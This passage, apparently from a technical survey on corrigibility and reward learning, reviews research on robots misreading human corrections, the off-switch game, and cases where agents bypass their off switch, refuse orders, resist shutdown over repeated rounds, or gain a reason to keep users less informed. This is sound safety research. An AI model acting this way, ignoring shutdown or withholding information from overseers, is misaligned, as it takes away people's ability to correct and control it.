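Each time the human orders a⁺, the robot records an order for a, as it predicted. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and keeps performing a⁻ indefinitely, and the total loss grows without limit. If a⁺ is the command to shut down, the robot will ignore it permanently.

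This fault lies in how the robot identifies actions, so obeying orders doesn't prevent it. The robot performs a⁻ even during the ten rounds in which it is supposed to obey, and failing the test would make it keep doing so. A person watching could notice the problem in the first round, when the robot does something she hadn't ordered, but the robot can't notice it because it compares her orders with its predictions and both use the same faulty labels.

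A missing feature alone would not have this effect. If the robot could tell the two actions apart but had no feature that distinguished their value, it would rate them equally. Milli and colleagues assume in one of their convergence results that the robot breaks ties in favour of the human's order, and a robot with that rule would perform a⁺ when told to.

### Correcting a robot arm by hand

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) also studies missing features, using a physical robot arm that people correct by pushing it while it carries a cup. In the paper's opening example, a woman pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep farther from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it does have one for its distance from the table. Her push also brings the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to carry cups closer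 to the table.

The robot works out the path that the push would produce, compares that path's features with those of the path it had planned, and shifts its weights in the direction of the difference. This rule assumes that the person intended every change the push caused. Keeping a full probability distribution over the weights doesn't remove this assumption, because the robot still assumes that some setting of the weights is right.

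Bobu and colleagues add a check based on effort. If the woman had wanted the arm nearer the table, she could have pushed straight down. She pushed mostly sideways, which is a wasteful way to lower an arm, so she probably wanted something else. The robot finds the smallest push u\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and computes

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)],

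where k is the number of dimensions of the push, and ‖u‖² measures the effort it took. In this formula a large β̂ means that the push makes sense, so it runs the opposite way to the β in the softmax rule above.

Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, so k is 7, and a person pushes it with an effort of 10. If the smallest push with the same effect on the known features has an effort of 9, β̂ is 3.5, and the robot's features explain the push fairly well. If it has an effort of only 1, β̂ is about 0.4, and most of the person's effort went into something the robot doesn't represent.

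The robot then converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers already knew. Roughly, it multiplies the usual change in its weights by this probability, so a push changes the weights less when the features are less likely to explain it, and not at all when the probability is zero.

To collect those recordings, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the arm's height above the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. Each person pushed the arm once per run, and the robot didn't learn from the push. The researchers then analysed the same push with and without the feature the person had meant to correct. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p = 0.0017). Without it, the push still changed the robot's other features noticeably, and a robot using the simple rule would have learned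 from those changes.

A second experiment tested the method while the robot was learning. Another 12 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each participant tried both learning rules, on tasks where the robot had the relevant feature and tasks where it didn't. Participants saw the desired movement beforehand, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to teach.

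When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new rule brought its movement significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule. The published p-value is 0.0046, but the degrees of freedom printed beside it imply about 0.02, which is still significant at the usual threshold.

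### Declining to learn from a correction

The new rule stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but a robot with no feature for the angle of a cup still can't learn to keep it upright, however clearly people show it. Participants didn't rate the new rule significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. The arm gives way while someone pushes it, but if the robot learns nothing from the push, it returns to its original plan.

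In effect, the robot now ignores the person's correction instead of misinterpreting it. This is an improvement when its original plan was mostly right, as in the experiment, where the simple rule spoiled parts of the movement that had been fine. But it doesn't help when the person is pushing because the plan is dangerous in a way that the robot's reward model doesn't represent.

A later paper by the same group, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), suggests several ways a robot could respond when none of its hypotheses explains what a person does. A robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one assisting someone nearby might dismiss the correction and carry on. The robot described by Milli and colleagues responds to the same kind of evidence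 by giving up its own judgement and obeying.

The robot's best response depends on why the correction looks strange. It should carry on if someone bumped its arm by accident, but do what the person wants if she pushed the arm because she saw hot coffee about to spill. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave, and in both cases the human's behaviour looks random to the robot. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to wait for a human whose choices look random. A robot that used its estimate of the human's randomness to decide whether to defer would therefore trust the human least when its own model was most incomplete, unless its designers had programmed it to treat low confidence as a reason to ask or obey.

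Asking the human about a push seems safest when there is time, since a question does little harm if the push was an accident. But a robot with no concept of a cup's angle may not understand the answer, and an arm that is about to spill coffee needs to stop before it asks anything.

### When the wrong explanation fits

The 2020 paper also tests the idea on full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot's three features are efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It considers 19 combinations of weights and nine levels of confidence, and updates its belief about both together. If every combination of weights is most plausible at a low level of confidence, the robot has evidence that its features are inadequate.

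Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table. When they tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot usually had low confidence in every hypothesis, as intended.

The method became unreliable when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot became highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a shorter route that passed close to the laptop, and the robot correctly inferred that it didn't understand those demonstrations. With all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence remained fairly low, though it still slightly favored the explanation that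 the person wanted to protect the laptop.

The robot could also have low confidence in a correct model. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. Under the robot's definition of the feature, the ideal movement drops straight to the table and stays there, so a natural demonstration looked like a poor attempt. A single demonstration left the robot unsure what the person wanted, but it inferred the right answer from all 12 together.

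Bobu and colleagues expect the first problem to grow as robots consider more possible rewards, since a large enough set will usually contain a reward that fits any one demonstration. The robot with ten irrelevant features passed the obedience test for the same reason. They propose gathering more data from more varied situations, so that a wrong reward that fits one case fails to fit another. This problem complicates the advice to err on the side of extra features. A richer model is more likely to contain what the human cares about, but if it doesn't, the robot will need more evidence to detect that something is missing.

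### Asking about neglected features

Recent work has focused on a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but people have taught it badly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does.

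Merker and colleagues' method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People keep a feature nearly constant when they deliberately control it, so wide variation suggests that they neglected it. The robot compares this variation with the variation in simulations where it knows which features matter. It also uses a language model to judge which features are likely to be relevant to the task. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take that distance into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, they found that the robot recovered the person's reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones.

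A second paper by the same three researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask the human to choose between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and starts the features it considers irrelevant at weights near zero. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features. Averaged over 20 simulated cases, this starting belief led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features.

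In a study with 12 people, both the new starting belief and a spoken hint about what to attend to significantly improved the result. But the researchers told the robot which features people had neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify those features itself. In the simulations, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard good information, and it needed further answers to recover.

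Both methods assume that the robot's set of features already includes the relevant one, so neither would help a robot that has no feature for distance from people. The second method can also nearly exclude a feature that the robot does have. If the language model wrongly judges a feature to be irrelevant, the robot starts with a weight near zero for it. Ordinary questions can correct that weight, but when the robot tells people to attend only to certain features, it assumes that their answers reveal nothing about the other features, so the mistaken weight remains.

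Other methods make corrections less ambiguous or add new features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a person corrects the robot by moving an object in the scene while the robot's planned movement stays the same. A push on the arm can change several features at once, but here only the object that moved can explain the correction. The same paper describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which teaches a robot a feature it couldn't represent before. To teach it not to pass over a laptop, a person guides the arm several times from above the laptop to a point well away from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that is high at the start of each path and falls steadily towards the end, and the robot adds it to its features.

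If the robot's reward model had such a feature, the woman who pushed the arm away from her body could teach the robot what she meant. Someone would first have to realise that the feature was missing, which a low β̂ could indicate. CIRL fixes the set of possible rewards from the start, so adding a feature creates a new game with a larger set. The guarantee can apply to that game only if nothing else important is missing.

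## A block-building robot that misreads its partner

A robot can misinterpret a person's action even when its reward model includes every relevant feature. Lazarski and Fisac show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a game small enough to work out by hand. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the human knows which one she wants. The first two blocks form a stack that is part of both shapes, so the robot can't infer her goal from them. The low shape then needs two more blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one on top and one beside it. The human places the third block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

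### The limit on the robot's belief

The robot assumes that the human places blocks as if she were working alone, choosing any placement that suits the shape she wants without considering what the robot might conclude from it. If she wants the low shape, she has to put the third block beside the stack. If she wants the tall one, either placement is correct, so the robot expects her to choose each half the time.

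Let b be the robot's starting belief that she wants the low shape. If she puts her block beside the stack, Bayes' theorem gives

P(low | beside) = b × 1 / [b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½] = 2b/(1 + b).

No other move could raise the robot's belief in the low shape further, because a block on top is evidence against that shape. A more reliable human wouldn't help either, because the formula already assumes that the human never makes mistakes.

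If p is the robot's new belief in the low shape, putting the last block beside the stack earns 2p on average and putting it on top earns 2(1 − p), so the robot builds whichever shape it considers more probable. When b is 0.3, the limit is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had put her block on top, the robot would have ruled out the low shape and placed its block beside the stack, which also completes the tall one. Neither move gets her the low shape. The limit equals one half when 4b = 1 + b, so the same is true whenever b is below 1/3.

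Lazarski and Fisac also give a general version. Suppose k placements are equally good for the human's real goal, and these are among m placements that are equally good for the other goal. The limit is then mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). If k equals m, the robot learns nothing from her move and its belief stays at b.

The robot's reasoning is sound if people work alone. If 30% of people want the low shape and everyone places blocks as the robot expects, 0.46 is the correct posterior. A robot that always completes the tall shape then earns an average of 1.4 points per game, while one that responds to a block beside the stack by adding another there earns 1.3. But the posterior is wrong if people who want the tall shape deliberately avoid the ambiguous placement, because a block beside the stack is then much stronger evidence for the low shape than the robot assumes.

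### Treating moves as signals

A human who knows that the robot is trying to learn her goal has a reason to avoid ambiguous moves. Lazarski and Fisac call a human pedagogic if she chooses moves partly to inform the robot, and they call a robot pragmatic if it expects her to do so. To construct a pragmatic robot, they start with a human who works alone and a literal robot that assumes she is working alone. They then work out which moves a pedagogic human would make to get the best response from the literal robot. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching this pedagogic human.

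This works only if the literal robot that the human has in mind sometimes slips. With b at 0.3, a literal robot that never slipped would complete the tall shape whatever she did, so she would have no reason to prefer either placement. Lazarski and Fisac therefore assume that the literal robot follows the softmax rule. With its softmax parameter set to 1, her two placements have these values:

| What the human wants | Block beside the stack | Block on top |
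|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.08 | 1.76 |

A fully rational human puts her block beside the stack if she wants the low shape and on top if she wants the tall one. For any b above zero, when the pragmatic robot sees a block beside the stack, it becomes certain that she wants the low shape and completes it. Lazarski and Fisac compare this code to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussing it, such as noon for a meeting. The way a person would build alone gives both players a common starting point.

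Real people are not fully rational. Suppose the human also follows the softmax rule, with a rationality of 5 (in this paper, a larger value means a more reliable human). A block beside the stack then raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 30% to 93%. The signal is much less reliable if the robot starts at 1%. A human who wants the tall shape then gains only 0.017 points by putting her block on top. She would have to put it there about 99% of the time before a block beside the stack made the low shape more probable than the tall one.

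Lazarski and Fisac prove that their method is optimal for what they call action-separable games. In these games, a pedagogic human's best moves for each goal differ from her best moves for every other goal. The pair must also be able to signal and still earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. If the players are perfectly rational and these conditions hold, one round of reasoning about each other gives an optimal pair of strategies for the rest of the game. The block game qualifies because each signal is also a correct placement. The game with paperclips and staples doesn't, because the human's three possible first moves can't distinguish every value of θ. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks whether a game qualifies, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player.

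The experiments are calculations for the block game with different starting beliefs and levels of human rationality, and no people took part. As rationality increased, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's belief passed one half and approached certainty.

### When the human isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can also misread people. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human, who acts as if working alone, uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If a literal robot starts with a probability b that the grass is forbidden, seeing someone keep to the pavement raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b), or from 1/2 to 2/3.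 A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, even if the person didn't mean to communicate anything.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch can never do better than the reverse one, in which a literal robot watches a pedagogic human. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff the two share. The proof assumes that each robot is the best possible partner for the human it expects, and that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. Then

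U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human, and the last holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. The middle inequality is the assumption about the human. The result applies to every game where both players receive the same payoff, including CIRL games.

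In the block game, if 30% of people want the low shape and the robot knows this, the average payoffs are:

| Robot | Human teaches | Human works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 2 | 1.3 |
| Literal | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The theorem doesn't determine which robot to build, because a designer can't choose the human. The pragmatic robot earns 0.6 more than the literal one with a human who teaches and 0.1 less with a human who works alone, so it is the better choice if more than one person in seven teaches. If only 10% of people want the low shape, the pragmatic robot earns 0.2 more with teachers and 0.7 less with everyone else, so more than 78% of people would have to teach for it to be the better choice. When b is above 1/3, the choice makes no difference because both robots respond to the human in the same way.

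### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other, the researchers told people that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. People in this second condition were more likely to visit several safe colours or circle over safe tiles.

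Each robot watched a demonstration and guessed the reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. In simulations where teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic model predicts, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

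Real teachers evidently differed from the model. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people in the ordinary condition better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

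Milli and Dragan fitted a mixture model in which a person makes each move pedagogically with some probability and literally otherwise. It predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, but giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't make the robot's guesses about the reward any more accurate.

They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, there are two goals and nine recorded demonstrations, three of which are ambiguous. The first model makes the recorded demonstrations four times as probable as the second model does. But when a robot uses the models to infer the goals, the first gives the correct set of answers a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%, and the second gives it 4/27, or about 14.8%. (The published proof has a cube in place of a square, which would reverse the comparison.)

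The second model does better because its error offsets an error in the robot's prior, which gives the goals equal probability even though one of them occurs twice as often in the data. With the correct prior, the first model would do as well as the second. A designer who improves the human model while the prior is still wrong may therefore make the robot's conclusions worse.

Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to errors in the human model. They answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, however accurate the model is, and so gives her more control over the outcome. This is true of the block game, where she can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing where to put her block, while the literal robot completes only the tall shape when b is below 1/3.

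The same responsiveness helps people when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that its partner wants the low shape, but half of all people want it. The literal robot then averages 1 point per game, while the pragmatic robot averages 2 with people who teach and 1.5 even with people who work alone. Milli and Dragan's test doesn't measure this advantage, because their robots started with equal probabilities for all eight reward functions.

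But a person can use that control only if they know how the robot interprets their moves. Someone who wants the tall shape but puts a block beside the stack, not meaning it as a signal, will get the low one. Lazarski and Fisac have no data on whether people would learn to avoid this, and Ho's participants often departed from the pedagogic model even when they had a financial incentive to teach. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, which may mean making them simpler.

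### Errors in the assumed noise level

A robot can also be right about what the human is trying to do but wrong about how often she makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues study this error in their repeated game, where the human follows the softmax rule. They prove in Theorem 5 that a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate makes the same choices whatever noise level it assumes, whereas the Bayes-optimal robot's choices may depend on that level.

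Under the softmax rule, the probability of an order depends on the weights θ and the noise β only through the ratio θ/β, so a wrong β only rescales the first robot's estimate of the weights. If β is really 2 and the robot assumes 4, its estimate of every weight doubles, but its ranking of the actions stays the same. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method that in effect sets β to 1, works well in practice.

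The Bayes-optimal robot also has a prior, and a wrong β changes how much weight it gives to orders relative to that prior. The gardening robot, for example, overestimated how often owners misspeak, so it gave the order too little weight and cut the hedge.

The limit in the block game would also not apply to a maximum likelihood robot, even if it assumed that the human was working alone. On that assumption, a human who wants the low shape always puts her block beside the stack, and one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. The robot therefore infers from a block beside the stack that she wants the low shape, whatever b is. It makes the same moves as the pragmatic robot and earns the same payoffs, including the lower 1.3 with people who work alone.

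Ignoring the prior loses reward when the prior is right. In the district where 90% of owners want trim hedges, the maximum likelihood robot obeys a first order to leave the hedge alone, so it gives up the average gain of 0.15 that the Bayes-optimal robot would get. Theorem 5 also requires the human's noise level to stay the same. If she gives some orders carefully and others carelessly, a robot that assumes equal noise relies too much on the careless ones. The set of possible reward weights must also include every rescaled version of the true weights, which may not hold if the robot considers only a short list of rewards.

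### How much damage a wrong human model can do

Hong and colleagues proved a worst-case theorem and a linear bound under a smoothness condition, and they also tested how errors in the human model relate to errors in the inferred reward in practice. In one simulated task, a person crosses a grid towards a goal whose reward the robot has to infer, and can stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the human model.

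Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. People tended not to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed near-perfect play misjudged the pad's position, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the real behaviour into its human model. The unknown reward in this game is a single number, so the result may not carry over to a robot that must infer many things at once.

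The theoretical bound is too loose to certify a particular robot. For a human who undervalues the future, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour by

2|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ\* are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 50. A model with a divergence that large would be useless for predicting what people do. The bound does imply that the damage shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the real one, provided the smoothness condition holds.

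In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the error in the inferred reward to stay below a chosen threshold, and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' linear bound, which depends on a condition that real behaviour may not satisfy.

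The choice of human model affects how much error a robot can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a model of a perfectly rational human is not robust to any misspecification, while the softmax model is robust to many kinds. In the block game, if a human who wants the low shape puts her block on top by mistake, a robot that assumes she never makes mistakes becomes certain that she wants the tall one. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which errors the softmax model can tolerate also depends on how one measures the error in the reward.

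A person's behaviour may also change while the robot is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose the robot knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually falls to zero. If it faces the same options each time, it can do almost as well as the person by copying their previous choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better one option is than another. The hotel assistant needed to know this to decide whether to override Alice's refusal.

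Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, however, that the robot can learn the rewards if the person chooses by the softmax rule and their own estimates of the rewards become accurate. The robot can then infer how much the person values each option from how often they choose it.

### Choosing a human model for Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a human model for AssistanceZero, their Minecraft assistant, which helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. They then compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward, three imitated the recorded people, and three used a method called piKL, which plans ahead but stays close to an imitation of human play.

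The table covers four of the models. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts what people do when an assistant is helping them, so lower is better. The other columns give the share of a house that each model, and the real people, completed when building alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.24 | 79% | 100% |
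| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.52 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.99 | 9% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 2.20 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The PPO model approximates the noisily rational human assumed in most CIRL theory, and it was the worst predictor of the eight models. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated, so it built much more slowly than people do. The piKL model predicted actions slightly less well but built at close to a human pace.

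Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each one with the other seven. The piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, judged by how much of the house was built and how many actions the simulated human needed. As with the tile demonstrations, the model that predicted people best was not the most useful for the robot, although here the likely reason is that the model builds slowly.

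Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model based on all the sessions. With that model as the human, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the human's place-and-break actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The researchers didn't test assistants trained with the other human models on real people, so we can't attribute the ratings to the choice of model. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two incorrect blocks the assistant had placed, it often broke the remaining ones itself.

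## Disobedience by an agent whose beliefs are correct

Even a robot with the correct prior, reward family and human model would refuse some orders, and in some games it would also bypass its off switch, so refusing an order is not necessarily a mistake. These cases provide a standard for judging the refusals of a robot whose beliefs may be wrong.

The simplest case is Theorem 3 of Milli and colleagues, which states that the optimal robot in their repeated game obeys every order if and only if the human is rational.

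Suppose first that the human is rational and the robot knows it. Each order then rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. For every θ that remains, the current order o satisfies θ·φ(o) ≥ θ·φ(a) for every action a. The inequality also holds for the average of the remaining θs, so the robot does best by obeying.

Now suppose the optimal robot obeys every order, so its autonomy advantage is always zero. If its prior gives the true θ some weight, its estimate of θ converges to the truth and its advantage approaches the maximum possible, which is the average gap in reward between the best action and the one the human orders. Since the advantage is always zero, this gap must also be zero, so the human always orders the best action.

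The second half of the proof concerns the long run. If a gardening robot starts at even odds on whether its owner wants the hedge cut, it obeys the owner's first order even if owners misspeak a quarter of the time. But if the owner says "leave" twice and then "cut", the odds are still three to one that the owner wants the hedge left alone, so the robot refuses the third order.

Milli and colleagues also show that the robot's eventual advantage is larger when the human is less reliable, but takes longer to reach. Once the robot knows what the owner wants, it gains 0.25 more per order than an obedient robot if she misspeaks 25% of the time, and 0.1 more if she misspeaks 10% of the time. But it learns more slowly from the less reliable owner, because each of her orders changes the odds by a factor of only three, compared with nine for the more reliable owner.

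*Should Robots be Obedient?* gives the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Suppose the car initially believes there is a 10% chance that manual driving would be better now. The owner is 20 times as likely to request manual driving when it would be better as when it wouldn't, while the child is equally likely to switch it on either way. The owner's request raises the car's estimate to 69%, and the child's leaves it at 10%. If wrongly keeping control and wrongly giving it up would be equally bad, the car should hand control to the owner and refuse the child.

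### When the human and the AI see different things

Theorem 3 assumes that a rational human knows which action is best. Garber et al. drop this assumption in the partially observable off-switch game, where the human and the AI share a payoff and know the rules and probabilities, but each sees only part of the situation. The AI has the same three options as the robot in the original off-switch game. A rational human makes the best choice she can, given what she sees and what she knows about the AI's strategy.

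In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
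|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects to lose 1 on average by running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects to gain 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best possible in this game. In one case out of four, the AI runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the user would have stopped if she had known everything. The AI bypasses her even though its beliefs are correct and she is rational.

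If the AI could also tell her which kind of code it had written, it could always ask, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber et al. prove that an AI that can communicate everything it sees can always leave the decision to a rational human without losing reward. The same holds if the human already has all the AI's relevant information, as in the original off-switch game. If instead the AI has all the human's relevant information, it never needs to ask.

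Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the AI defer less, even though it seems likely to have the opposite effect. In a variant of the file game, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The first type of code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these versions, and the second is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on both older versions, and the AI does best by always asking. If she sees the whole number, she can safely approve the second type on version 1.1, but she would also approve the first type there and refuse it on version 1.0, where it works. The AI therefore runs the first type without asking.

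The table lists this example and three others from Garber et al. Each change makes the AI ask less often.

| Change | How often the AI asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees her full version number | Always → 1/2 | 1 → 1.33 |
| AI can't tell "some bugs" from "many bugs" | 2/3 → 1/3 | 1.83 → 1.67 |
| AI can send one of two messages instead of none | Always → as rarely as one likes | 7.5 → 9.75 |
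| Human loses a one-bit message to the AI | 2/5 → 1/5 | 1.3 → 1 |

In the second example, an AI offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. It can safely proceed without asking when there are many bugs, because both kinds of programmer benefit. When it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it proceeds in both cases, although an expert with only some bugs would be better off without its help. Limiting what the AI can see makes it both less deferential and less useful in this example.

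In the third example, the AI uses its two messages to distinguish two difficult cases and stops asking about a third, which can occur almost every time. With the published payoffs, it could do equally well by always asking and using one message for two of the cases, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie. With a third message, it could go back to always asking.

When both players choose the best possible strategies, more information or communication never lowers their payoff. But a real person may not work out what the AI's decision to ask implies. In an example with such a user, the average payoff is 1/3 if she can distinguish all three of her possible situations, and 1/2 if she can only tell the worst one from the other two. With less information she approves more often, and the AI switches itself off when her approval would do harm. An AI built to help her would therefore have a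 reason to keep her less informed.

Garber et al. allow that these refusals could still be harmful, because the shared payoff may leave out some of what people care about. The user might well mind that the AI ran its code without asking. They also leave open how often such situations arise in practice. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims to guarantee deference in a single round of this game by ranking deference strictly above the task.

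### A hundred rounds

Expecting to be useful later can also give an agent a reason to stay on. Garber et al. credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original off-switch result requires human feedback to be free. Freedman and Gleave's online post about the fragility of that result also examines the assumptions that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational.

In a repeated game of 100 rounds, the robot can take action a, which is worth −1 each time, or action b, which is worth 1, but it doesn't know these values. In the first round it proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that a is worth zero or less. In a one-round game, it would then have no reason to stay on. With 99 rounds left, it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the first round, and proposes b in the second. If the human approves, it earns 99 by taking b in every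 remaining round, while shutting down would have earned 0. Even if the robot thought b had only a 1% chance of being worth 1 and was otherwise worth 0, it would expect to earn 0.99 by staying on.

The human is rational, and the robot has made no error about her. It disobeys because she can reply only "go ahead" or "shut down", so it learns nothing about b from her answer about a. Theorem 3 doesn't apply, because in the game it covers, she could have ordered b.

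Freedman and Gleave restore shutdown by adding a third reply, "wait", which means the robot should stay on but not take the proposed action. A rational human who knows that b is worthwhile will say "wait" when the robot proposes a. If she says "shut down" instead, the robot can infer that b isn't worthwhile either, so it has nothing to gain by continuing.

This solution depends on the human never confusing the two replies. Suppose the robot initially thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and the human gives the wrong reply 1% of the time. After "shut down", the robot still gives b a 1% chance of being good. Staying on and asking about b, more than once if necessary, is worth a little under 1 on average, so the robot disobeys again. Even a small chance of a mistake is enough to make the robot disobey when asking carries no penalty and many rounds remain.

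Freedman and Gleave expect mistakes to become more common as plans get longer, because plans with many steps and conditions are hard to judge. As a workaround, they suggest that the human approve only plans in which the robot proposes each small action before taking it. She can then judge the actions one at a time, and is less likely to be wrong about each.

### What a question costs

This workaround requires a great many questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but answering it would take so much of her time that the robot would be nearly useless.

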